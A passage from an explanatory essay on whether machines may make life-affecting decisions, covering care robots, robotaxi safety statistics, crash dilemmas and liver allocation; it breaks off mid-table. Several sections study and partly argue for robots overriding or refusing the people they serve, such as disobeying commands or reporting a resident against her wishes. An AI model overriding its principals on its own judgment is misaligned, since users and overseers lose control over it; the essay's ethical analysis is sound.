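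The best argument for alerting the woman's daughter is that the woman's life may be at stake and her daughter may be more persuasive. But the alert would break a confidence about the woman's own body. She could also turn the robot off if she finds that it informs on her, and then it would not call anyone when she falls. The case for an alert is stronger if she agreed at the outset that the robot would report three missed doses in a row, but she can normally withdraw that permission while she has mental capacity.

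The robot would be wrong to compel her, whether by holding her down, crushing the tablet into her porridge, or withholding breakfast until she swallows the tablet.

*If she has dementia*, the diagnosis alone does not determine whether the robot should respect her refusal, because a person with dementia may understand one decision and not another. But if she no longer knows what the tablet is for and believes she took it an hour ago, her refusal and her demand for secrecy matter much less. The robot should then alert someone, because a person who knows her has to judge what she understands and what is best for her. It can still offer the tablet again after lunch, as human carers often do. It should not force her, even where the law would let people treat her without her consent, because deciding to use force means judging whether any gentler option is left. After a missed morning dose, there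 is usually time to ask someone.

If she walks out of the front door at night towards a busy road, the robot may have only seconds to act. Standing in her way while it calls for help seems justified, because the restraint is brief, the danger is immediate, and she would probably have wanted it when she was well.

Robots will often be unable to tell whether a resident has capacity. Reporting every odd refusal would deprive older people of the privacy that younger adults take for granted, but never reporting any would mean missing the onset of dementia. Designers have to choose a threshold here too, but capacity, unlike heart rate, has no simple measure.

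*If someone else is in danger.* Now suppose she has capacity, but she has fainted twice this week and is about to drive her grandson to school. Forcing her to take the tablet is still wrong, but she has no right to keep the risk secret from the people responsible for the boy. The robot should tell her that it will warn his parents unless she calls off the drive, and then warn them if she doesn't. It should tell them that she may faint at the wheel, without disclosing her medical history. It may also refuse to fetch her car keys.

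Of the four responses, alerting someone depends most on the facts. Forcing her to take the tablet stays wrong in all three versions.

### How people judge a robot that uses force

Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, tested a harsher version of the refused tablet case on more than 2,000 people. In their story, set in 2035, a doctor orders a nurse to make sure that a patient takes a medicine, but the patient refuses. As far as the nurse knows, the medicine would help but is not absolutely necessary. The nurse, either a human or a robot, then forces the patient to take it or respects the refusal. Each participant read one version of the story and rated the nurse's conduct on ten items, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

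In the first experiment, 135 visitors to a Finnish library approved less of using force than of respecting the refusal. They rated a robot nurse that used force about one point lower than a human nurse who did the same. When the nurse respected the refusal, ratings for the robot and the human did not differ significantly.

Three further experiments tested other explanations.

| What the researchers varied | Participants | How much lower a robot that used force scored than a human |
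|---|---|---|
| Whether colleagues found the nurse competent | 981 | 0.58 points if competent, 0.68 if incompetent |
| Whether the patient was alive the next day | 268 | 0.56 points if alive, 0.70 if dead |
| Whether the order came from a human or an AI doctor | 500 | Significantly lower again |

So a belief that robots are clumsy does not fully explain the gap, and the gap does not depend on a bad outcome. Participants did, however, prefer that an incompetent human nurse follow the doctor's order, perhaps because they trusted the doctor's judgment more than the nurse's. They made no such exception for an incompetent robot.

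The story favours refusal because the nurse has reason to think the patient could manage without the medicine. Participants might have been more lenient if the patient had been certain to die. The gap may also depend on physical force, and might shrink if the robot only insisted. AlphaGalileo's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less*, a summary of later research by Laakasuo's team, reports that the difference between human and AI decision-makers disappeared when an awake patient asked for euthanasia, which suggests that the patient's wishes matter too.

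Interviews by the same team suggest why force by a robot might be worse, though the ratings do not prove that it is. An anthropologist read the story to 30 Finnish care home residents aged 69 to 97. Many were so troubled by the patient's loss of control that they forgot a robot was involved. When asked to imagine a human nurse instead, some found the force more disturbing because a human would know what she was doing. Others pointed out that a human nurse can explain herself, or go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant. Anyone who overrides a refusal should be able to hear the objection and reconsider, and a robot that cannot do this lacks something that the use of force requires.

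### Robots that refuse orders

In these experiments, the robot had to disobey the doctor to respect the patient. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) argues that designers should build robots capable of such refusals. Its model is the guide dog, which learns in training to stay put if its blind handler orders it forward when a car is coming.

Mirsky breaks the skill into five steps, from a scheme she developed with Peter Stone. The robot has a standing goal, such as keeping its user safe. It works out the user's immediate goal, then infers how the user plans to reach it. It checks whether the plan conflicts with either goal. If so, it mediates by asking a question, suggesting another route or, if necessary, overriding the command. For example, a guide robot might safely obey a command to turn left but still suggest a different street, because the turn leads to a crossing its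 user cannot manage.

The analogy works well when the robot and the user want the same thing and the robot has better information. The handler wants to cross the road safely and does not know about the car. The woman who refuses her tablet knows what it does but disagrees about whether the benefit is worth the nausea, and better sensors would not settle that disagreement. A robot whose standing goal is "keep her safe" will find a conflict and may override her, while one whose goal is "help her live as she has chosen" will not. So in her case, the wording of the standing goal determines the result before the robot begins the five steps.

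The form of disobedience also matters. A robot that refuses to hand over a fourth sleeping pill leaves the resident as free as she would be without it, but one that takes the bottle from her hand restricts her freedom. Mirsky notes that guide dogs sometimes go further than refusal and pull their handlers away from an obstacle. That lasts only a moment and serves a goal the handler shares. Some of her other examples need more justification. If a driverless car broke the speed limit because a passenger was ill, for instance, other people on the road would bear part of the risk.

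Refusal can be dangerous too. *ARC*, a draft proposal from the company Wybe Labs (Eide and Holt, 2026), describes a care-home resident who tells a robot, "Give me my insulin." Under the proposal, the robot should recognise that it has no authority to give it, decline politely, alert the nursing staff and record the exchange. That seems right in a care home with a nurse down the corridor, but in a house with no nurse, someone who cannot inject herself may become seriously ill while she waits for someone to respond.

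### Sharkey's warning about robot carers

Even a robot that handled every refusal well might do harm if it replaced human care. In *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics* (Science, 2008), the computer scientist Noel Sharkey warned about robots that look after children and older people. He worried less about accidents than about what families would do once the robots were safe. Parents who trusted a robot to prevent injuries might leave a child with it for many hours or even days, and nobody knew how that would affect the child. Sharkey pointed to experiments in which young monkeys became severely disturbed when they could form attachments only to inanimate substitutes for a mother. He accepted that robots could help older people stay independent, but feared that others would leave them in the care of machines with too little human company. He called for ethical guidelines before this happened.

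The monkeys suffered far more severe deprivation than a child who spends an afternoon with a robot, so little can be inferred from them about ordinary use. There is now some direct evidence on older people. Market Business News describes a 2025 review of 41 studies of robots in later life, which found benefits for depression and quality of life but also concerns about usability and safety. The benefits count against the idea that robots necessarily make people lonelier, but they don't address Sharkey's main worry that robots will replace visits. A daughter who used to drop in each morning to check that a parent had taken their tablets may stop coming once a robot does it, and no safety test would count her absence as a harm.

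### What the safety standard covers

ISO 13482 is the international safety standard for personal care robots. The current edition dates from 2014. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) is a draft of the second edition, which ISO says had reached the final approval stage by June 2026.

Under the draft, manufacturers should identify hazards, design them out where possible, add safeguards for the rest and tell users about any remaining risk. It covers batteries, collisions, stability while carrying loads, stopping and cyber security. It includes a warning that one set of figures on how fast people approach machines may not suit older people and children. Only one of its many clauses is specifically about autonomous decisions and actions.

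The draft excludes robots that are medical devices, so a home-care humanoid that folds towels and gives injections would need to meet other rules for the injections. The draft also deals primarily with human safety rather than respect for a person's decisions. A robot could stay within every limit on force and still wrong someone by restraining her. Research has a similar emphasis. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer addressed ethics or standards.

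### ARC's limits on bodily contact

Eide and Holt want to fill part of this gap with permits. Under ARC, a permit would allow one robot to do one kind of task at one site. Each permit would have an autonomy level, from A0, where a person steers the robot, to A5, where the robot is fully autonomous. No robot can currently earn A5. The highest level available would depend partly on how closely the task involves someone's body.

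| Contact class | Household example | Highest autonomy level |
|---|---|---|
| C0, no contact | Tidying an empty room | A4, high autonomy within limits |
| C1, proximity and interaction | Bringing a meal | A4, high autonomy within limits |
| C2, physical assistance | Helping someone out of a chair | A2, supervised, with a person watching live |
| C3, clinical and bodily procedures | Injecting insulin | A1, assistance under continuous supervision |

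A sensible reason for the C2 cap is that whoever helps a person to stand has to notice a wince, a sudden dizzy spell or a change of mind, and a mistake can break a hip before anyone can correct it. Eide and Holt's own support for the cap is weaker, because they cite a paper on older people's perceptions of social robots, which is better evidence of what people want than of what robots can do.

This cap would be hardest on people who live alone. A resident who needs help to reach the toilet at night would have to wait for a supervisor to connect, and would then have a stranger watching. If she fell, the robot could call for help but would not be allowed to lift her without a supervisor. Under ARC's fallback procedure, a robot in difficulty secures what it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits, which may leave someone on a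 cold floor for hours. Remote workers could shorten the delay, and The Robot Report has published a proposal for fleets of humanoids that they would operate in homes and eldercare facilities. But live supervision occupies a worker the whole time, so it saves travel more than labour.

The C3 cap reserves clinical acts for qualified staff, who know the patient's history and can answer for a mistake that may be hard to undo. But ARC would forbid automated insulin pumps if it applied to them, because they carry out a clinical act inside the body hundreds of times a day without anyone watching. The pump is acceptable partly because it makes one narrow decision from a measured signal, which suggests that the range of choices matters more than the degree of contact. A robot can kill a resident without touching her if it brings her the wrong tablets. A strict C3 cap also means that someone who lives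 alone and cannot inject herself needs a daily visit from a nurse or has to move into a care home.

Robots in private homes face a further restriction, because ARC does not let a robot carry over its record from a hospital or care home. Diligent Robotics reports more than 1.25 million autonomous hospital deliveries by its robot Moxi, but these would not count towards a household permit. Homes do vary more than hospital corridors, as the failures in Figure's trials illustrate. For a care-home robot that works near residents, Eide and Holt suggest at least 400 supervised hours at the site, with no more than one intervention in that time. They give no figure for private homes. If the same minimum applied there, a robot supervised for two hours a day would need 200 days to reach it.

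Even that would not rule out rare disasters. A robot that seriously injured someone once every 133 hours on average would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 400 hours without seriously injuring anyone. Eide and Holt present their thresholds as proposals that need testing. They would suspend a permit after a minor injury or a near miss.

Under ARC, the site's operator and a named responsible person give the final authorisation. In a care home, these are members of staff. In the home of someone who lives alone, the resident may be the only candidate for either role, and she would then have to supervise the robot while it lifts her.

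## Is it enough that a machine causes fewer deaths than people do?

Under the outcome standard, a machine may make decisions that affect people's lives if it reliably causes fewer deaths than the people it replaces. No household robot has worked long enough for anyone to know how often it would seriously injure someone, but driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles, so they can be used to test the standard.

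Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people in a city, and driverless cars would kill 50 on the same trips. Banning the cars would then lead to 50 more deaths. Nobody could tell which of the 100 would have lived without the ban, but their deaths matter as much as any others. Doctors reason in a similar way when they choose a defibrillator's settings by how many patients survive. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* quotes the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, who points out that researchers stop a drug trial early when the drug works so well that giving anyone a placebo would be unethical. Some defenders of autonomous weapons similarly argue that these weapons could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

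### Waymo's safety record

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, an Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis. On its safety page, Waymo compares 271.3 million driverless miles, driven in five urban areas up to June 2026, with human driving in the same places. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with an injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. In the latter group, they had about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

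The crash counts come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires of every operator, and they include crashes that were someone else's fault. The human figures come from police records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. In these figures, Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that increase, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

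Waymo made this comparison itself, although it publishes the data and its employees have described the method in peer-reviewed papers. The best independent check is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 that involved self-driving cars from several companies. Companies must report scrapes that ordinary drivers would ignore, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymos with no human driver were involved in 64 of the crashes they judged reportable, over about 50 million miles.

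| Analysis | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

The two analyses count injuries differently, so their injury rates differ, but the reductions are almost the same. Teoh and colleagues still relied on Waymo's own mileage figures. They found that Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin, where it had only two such crashes. These results cover only Waymo. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its competitors do not publish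 their mileage, so nobody can work out their crash rates.

The circumstances of the crashes also favour Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. A moving Waymo hit someone and plausibly shared the blame in only one crash, when it struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 miles an hour. However, Waymo wrote the crash descriptions.

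Waymo's staff can also advise a car remotely when it meets something confusing, so the company's safety record reflects the work of both the cars and the staff. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reports that the robotics researcher Missy Cummings considers safety claims incomplete without details of this help. The outcome standard allows remote help, but a company that cut its remote staff could not assume that its record would continue.

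### How many miles would prove fewer deaths?

Injuries are common enough to compare after a few million miles, but deaths are much rarer. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers do.

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a fatal crash. If its true death rate is *r* per mile, the chance of this record is e^(−*rn*). The chance falls as *r* rises, and statisticians use the rate at which it reaches 5% as the 95% upper bound. Solving e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

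According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), the US had 1.10 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2025. A self-driving fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.000000011, or about 273 million, miles without a death to bring the 95% upper confidence bound on its death rate down to that level. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles.

Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles, which would almost be enough if nobody had died. But by January 2026 they had been in two fatal crashes, although Zipper reports that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. In the second, according to *Data*, an article on Waymo's Phoenix record, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell, and another car then hit him and drove off. Federal data up to May 2026 include no later death.

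When a fleet has had fatal crashes, the bound is the fatal crash rate at which it would have that many or fewer only 5% of the time. In the next table, each fatal crash counts as one death.

| Fatal crashes in *n* miles | 95% upper bound on the death rate | Miles needed to match the US rate of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*n* | 273 million |
| 1 | 4.74/*n* | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.30/*n* | 573 million |
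| 3 | 7.75/*n* | 705 million |

With two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate is 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the national rate. The best single estimate is much lower, at 0.74, but such estimates are unstable. In Zipper's article, the Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman divided the same two deaths by the 127 million miles Waymo had then driven and found that its death rate was higher than the average American driver's. By June the mileage had more than doubled, and the same calculation gave Waymo a lower rate than the average driver's.

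Raifman's comparison is also unfair to Waymo. The national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while Waymo's count includes every fatal crash that involved one of its cars. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo's cars drove. Waymo's cars were in two, but a fleet no safer than those drivers would be in two or fewer about 6% of the time. So Waymo's cars are probably in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers, but the evidence falls just short of the usual 95% standard, and Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths.

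The comparison also depends on which deaths are counted, as a third case shows. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). His death would count against Waymo in these statistics, but few people would say that a machine's decision killed him.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion needed to estimate the death rate to within 20%. Waymo now has thousands of cars and probably drove over 100 million miles in the seven months that Understanding AI reviewed, so covering 275 million miles is now feasible. But Waymo reached this scale by carrying the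 public, so people on the road bore the risk while it gathered the evidence.

Road mileage need not be the only evidence that a self-driving car is safe. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that road miles should add to the confidence that earlier safety work has already justified. Waymo, for example, simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results support the road data, but a simulation can test only the situations its designers include.

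### Which human should the machine beat?

Waymo's comparison group is everyone who drives in the area, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than this group's does not make a car "safe". Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. Removing that share of deaths from the 2025 figures, without changing the mileage, would cut the death rate to about 0.65 per 100 million miles. A fleet would then need to drive about 460 million miles without a death to show that it matches this rate. This estimate is rough because alcohol does not cause every crash it is present in and nobody knows how many miles drunk people drive.

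The right comparison depends on who would otherwise be driving. A robotaxi that takes home someone who would have driven drunk prevents far more harm than one that replaces a sober taxi driver. Waymo says no public data exist for a comparison with taxi drivers. It does cite a study, carried out with the insurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars. The human-driven cars were recent models, so newer cars alone can't explain the difference.

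A regulator can reasonably start by comparing the machine with the average driver, because average drivers cause the deaths that the machine might prevent. A careful driver deciding whether to let the machine drive has good reason to want it to be safer than the average driver.

### Mistakes a person would not make

Driverless cars avoid many human errors but make some strange ones. Waymo cars have driven into floodwater and past stopped school buses, and during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 many stopped and blocked junctions. Henry Liu, who directs a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which driverless cars crash or have to hand over control are routine for people.

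The worst case involved Cruise, a competitor that has since closed. In 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The car braked, but she ended up underneath it, and it dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to the kerb. Two years later, a teenager in Arizona got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. In both cases a human driver would probably have understood that someone was trapped, and would have stayed still in the first case and moved off the foot in the second.

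A defender of the outcome standard can reply that a drunk driver's fatal mistake is no better than a robot's just because it is easier to understand, since the victim dies either way. But strange errors do matter for predicting future deaths. Human drivers make their mistakes mostly independently, whereas thousands of cars with the same software can all fail in the same way on the same day. An update can also change how the cars drive overnight, so a good record may belong to software that the company no longer uses. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, therefore suggests restarting the mileage count after each major update.

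Waymo answers that it tests every major update and that dividing its mileage into smaller parts would weaken the statistics. Both points are fair. Koopman's proposal would leave a frequently updated fleet with very little evidence about deaths at any given time. One great advantage of shared software is that a company can correct an error in every car at once, if the correction works.

### People who never ride in one

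Passengers choose to take a robotaxi, but pedestrians and cyclists get none of its convenience and never agreed to its risks. If driverless cars saved 40 passengers a year and killed 10 more pedestrians, total deaths would fall, but pedestrians could fairly object that they had been put in more danger to make passengers safer.

Waymo's figures suggest that this is not happening. Its cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists than human drivers did. Teoh and colleagues' smaller sample cannot confirm the result for cyclists because it includes only three crashes with them. The true rate could be anything from 62% lower than that of human drivers to nearly four times as high. If the reduction holds, people outside the car have a reason to accept these cars even though nobody asked them, because each person is safer than before. That reasoning applies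 to risks spread over people whom nobody can yet identify, and does not settle whom a car should hit when a crash is unavoidable.

About half of the Waymos in the driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside, which lowers the number of injuries even if the driving is no better. Waymo replies that crashes serious enough to set off an airbag also fell by 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

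Robotaxis could also increase traffic. At Waymo's injury rates, replacing one mile of human driving prevents enough crashes to offset those from about four and a half extra robotaxi miles, so some empty driving between passengers does not cancel the benefit. But when a passenger would otherwise have walked or taken a train, the trip replaces no human driving and adds risk. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while Waymo's crash rate per mile has been falling.

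City-wide figures do not yet show a benefit from robotaxis. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) reports that San Francisco had 26 road deaths in 2023 and 27 in 2025, and that injuries hardly changed. Robotaxis still do too little of the city's driving for these figures to be strong evidence against them, but the figures do suggest that robotaxis have not already solved the city's road safety problem.

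### The California freeway ban

A machine can have an excellent average safety record and still perform badly in some conditions. A car with a tenth of the human death rate on 95% of its miles and five times the human rate on the other 5% would cause about 65% fewer deaths than people overall. If people drove that 5% instead, the reduction would be more than 85%.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) applied a similar idea to Waymo. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The ban will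 last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, but its cars may still use ordinary streets. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in other states.

Waymo's 82% figure excludes freeways, so even under a standard that counts deaths, it was no evidence about the cars' safety there. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, but the DMV had reason to doubt that the problem would go away. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over the same weakness. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that the recall report described more than a dozen earlier incursions.

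If a regulator waited for enough deaths to draw a statistical conclusion, construction workers would die before it acted. Near misses are weaker evidence, but they are available sooner. The ban may put some passengers at greater risk, because they will now make the same journeys with human drivers, who may be more dangerous on the rest of the freeway. Nobody can say how large that added risk is until Waymo has driven enough freeway miles for a comparison.

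### How much safer is safe enough?

One response to these problems is to wait until the cars are nearly perfect, but waiting could lead to more deaths. Waymo cites modelling by the research organisation RAND in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones. NHTSA's estimate implies about 36,600 road deaths in the US in 2025. If driverless cars did a tenth of the driving and caused 20% fewer deaths per mile, they would save about 730 lives a year, so a ten-year wait would mean about 7,300 more deaths. The number could be higher if companies need experience on real roads to improve their cars.

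This argument assumes that the cars are 20% safer, which is hard to establish. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports RAND's estimate that confirming a 20% improvement in the death rate would take 5 billion miles of driving. A company that releases a poor car too soon may also delay a good one. Teoh and colleagues recall that Uber and Cruise each shut down its driverless programme because of a single crash. In Uber's case, a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

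Many people want machines to be much safer than people, not just slightly safer. In three studies with 4,566 participants, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough*, found that consumers were reluctant to use driverless cars unless the cars met extremely high, perhaps unrealistic, safety standards. The researchers attribute this to two biases, both of which proved hard to correct. One is algorithm aversion, a tendency to trust a machine less than a person even when the machine performs better. The other is that most people think they drive better than average. Bonnefon explains in Inverse that if only 2% of drivers believed they were below average, only 2% would see a benefit in a car slightly better than average.

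These findings predate most of Waymo's driving, and they concern what people would buy, not what they may fairly demand of cars that others use. Overconfidence is a poor reason for a high standard, but there are better ones: the evidence about deaths is uncertain, a software fault can affect a whole fleet, and bystanders have not consented. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board, also wants self-driving cars to meet a higher standard than human drivers, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

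But a higher standard takes longer to prove. A fleet would have to drive nearly 1.4 billion miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it causes 80% fewer deaths than the US average. No company can drive that far without using public roads, so a regulator who demanded this proof before allowing any cars on them would never get it. The regulator can instead allow a few cars on slow streets at first, then expand or restrict the permission depending on the results. This lets evidence accumulate while exposing fewer people to an undiscovered fault.

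## May a machine choose who is saved when not everyone can be?

Even in a fleet of driverless cars with an excellent safety record, a car may be unable to avoid hitting somebody. If its brakes fail and there are people on both possible paths, it can spare one only by killing another. A transplant service with one liver and two dying patients has a similar problem. Consent can't settle either case, because both people want to live. Benefit to the person affected can't settle them either, because saving one person means the other dies.

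### The Moral Machine experiment

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) asked the public whom a driverless car should save when it cannot save everyone. Their website showed visitors a car that could not avoid a fatal crash, for instance because its brakes had failed. It could stay on course and kill one group of characters, or swerve and kill another. Visitors chose the outcome they preferred, usually in sessions of 13 dilemmas. They made 39.61 million decisions in 233 countries and territories.

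The dilemmas differed in nine ways: whether the characters were humans or pets, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. The researchers varied these factors separately so they could estimate how much each one mattered.

Visitors most strongly preferred sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. When choosing between younger and older characters, they spared the younger about three times in four, so the probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for younger characters than for older ones. Visitors had weaker preferences for sparing women, the physically fit and people of high status, and only a slight preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers.

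Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three cultural clusters with different preferences. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and strongest in a "Southern" one, made up mostly of Latin American countries and places with French influence. People in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly. That is a good reason not to program cars to follow local preferences, because they would then protect rich people best in the places where poor people are already worst off.

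The visitors chose to take part, so they were not necessarily representative of their countries. The dilemmas also treated every character's age and every death as certain, which Awad and colleagues concede is technologically unrealistic.

### Harris's objection

In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), the philosopher John Harris calls the experiment's assumptions "breathtakingly reckless". He explains why in *The moral status of so-called moral machines*, a talk at the University of Oxford, arguing that drivers may not kill innocent people just because the alternative is some risk to themselves, and that the same rule applies to driverless cars.

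Harris supports this with an English case from 1884, in which two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a comatose cabin boy. The court held that necessity was no defence to murder and sentenced them to death, although they served only six months. An engineer who programs a car to kill a bystander arguably has less excuse than the sailors, because the engineer is not in danger and has months to think.

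Harris also argues that a moral judgment requires weighing reasons, so counting preferences cannot produce one. He compares counting preferences to settling whether the world is flat by asking what shape people would like it to be.

Harris's criticism is partly unfair to Awad and colleagues, who write that policymakers should not treat their data as the final word. But they also hope machines will "unerringly follow" the moral preferences a community settles on, which is closer to the view he attacks. His argument about bystanders is convincing when a car would swerve into someone to protect its passengers. It is less helpful when the brakes have failed and pedestrians are on both paths, because the car will then kill someone whatever its designers decide.

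### Germany's rules for unavoidable crashes

*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report by a panel that Germany's transport minister appointed, contains 20 rules for driverless cars. Under these rules, manufacturers should first design cars to avoid dilemmas about whom to save. If a crash is unavoidable, the car must put human life before animals and property. The ninth rule "strictly" prohibits distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. This rule conflicts with the public's preference for sparing children, and Awad and colleagues warn of a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child in such a dilemma.

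The commission forbids "offsetting" victims, which means sacrificing one person to save several. But it says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, because the programmer, unlike someone at the scene, does not know who the victims will be. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be harmed.

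Suppose a car must hit either one person or a group of three. If each of the four people is equally likely to be the one alone, each has a 25% chance of dying if the car always hits the smaller group, and a 50% chance if it chooses between the two at random. All four therefore have a reason to agree to a rule of hitting the smaller group before they know where they will stand.

However, the commission requires that the programming reduce everyone's risk equally, and people are not equally likely to be in each position. Someone who always walks alone would do worse under a rule that saves the larger group than under a coin toss. The commission could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save.

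The commission also left unresolved a conflict between passengers and other people. Passengers have no duty to sacrifice themselves, but people who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved in it. The commission describes a car on a hillside road that must either drive over a cliff or endanger children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to die, but in a driverless car a programmer would have already made that choice for the passenger. The commission regards this as a threat to individual self-determination.

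### Why trolley cases may misdescribe driving

These dilemmas derive from the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. The driver of a runaway trolley can let it kill five people or turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez describe several philosophers' doubts about applying such cases to cars. In a trolley case, the car has exactly two options, and the outcome of each is certain. The philosopher Heather Roff points out that a car on a real road makes a long series of decisions under uncertainty, and each one changes the next.

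Johannes Himmelreich, another critic, would rather study ordinary situations, such as approaching a crossing where the view is poor or turning across oncoming traffic. After a crash like the one in Santa Monica, where a Waymo hit a child, asking how fast a car should drive past a school is more useful than asking how it should choose which child to hit.

Ordinary driving distributes danger between people. A car that overtakes a cyclist can leave more room only by moving closer to oncoming traffic. Suppose moving over lowers the chance of hitting the cyclist by three in a billion and raises the chance of a head-on collision by one in a billion. The move prevents more crashes than it causes, but it shifts some of the risk to people in cars. The software makes this trade-off every time the car overtakes a cyclist, so over billions of manoeuvres it affects who dies, even if no car ever faces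 a trolley case.

Awad and colleagues also recognise this, and note that cars must divide up risk even when harm is only possible. The critics' point therefore mostly changes the question to how much risk cyclists, pedestrians and passengers may each bear. Designers still need a policy on that, but they can write one that doesn't require cars to estimate anyone's age.

### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

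Transplant services have to choose between identifiable people, some of whom die waiting for a liver. According to NICE's *New machines that keep donor livers alive outside the body*, about 600 people in England are waiting for one, and the median wait for adults is about five months.

A transplant service can rank patients by need (how soon they would die without a transplant), by utility (how long they would live with one), or by benefit (the difference between the two). *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a UK simulation that compared all three. Ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the population the most years of life.

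The UK adopted that approach in March 2018 for livers from donors who had died through loss of brain function. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* sets out the order in which patients receive offers. "Super-urgent" patients, who will not live long without a transplant, come first, followed by a few small groups with special needs. The remaining adults are ranked by their Transplant Benefit Score.

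Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain the score in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* When a liver becomes available, the software uses 21 facts about each patient and seven about the donor to predict how long the patient would live with that liver and how long without a transplant. It counts only survival within the next five years. The software then subtracts the prediction without a transplant from the prediction with one and ranks patients by the difference. The patient at the top is offered the liver, and if they decline, it is offered to the next.

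### Two patients and one liver

An invented example shows how much the five-year limit matters.

| | Woman aged 30 | Man aged 62 |
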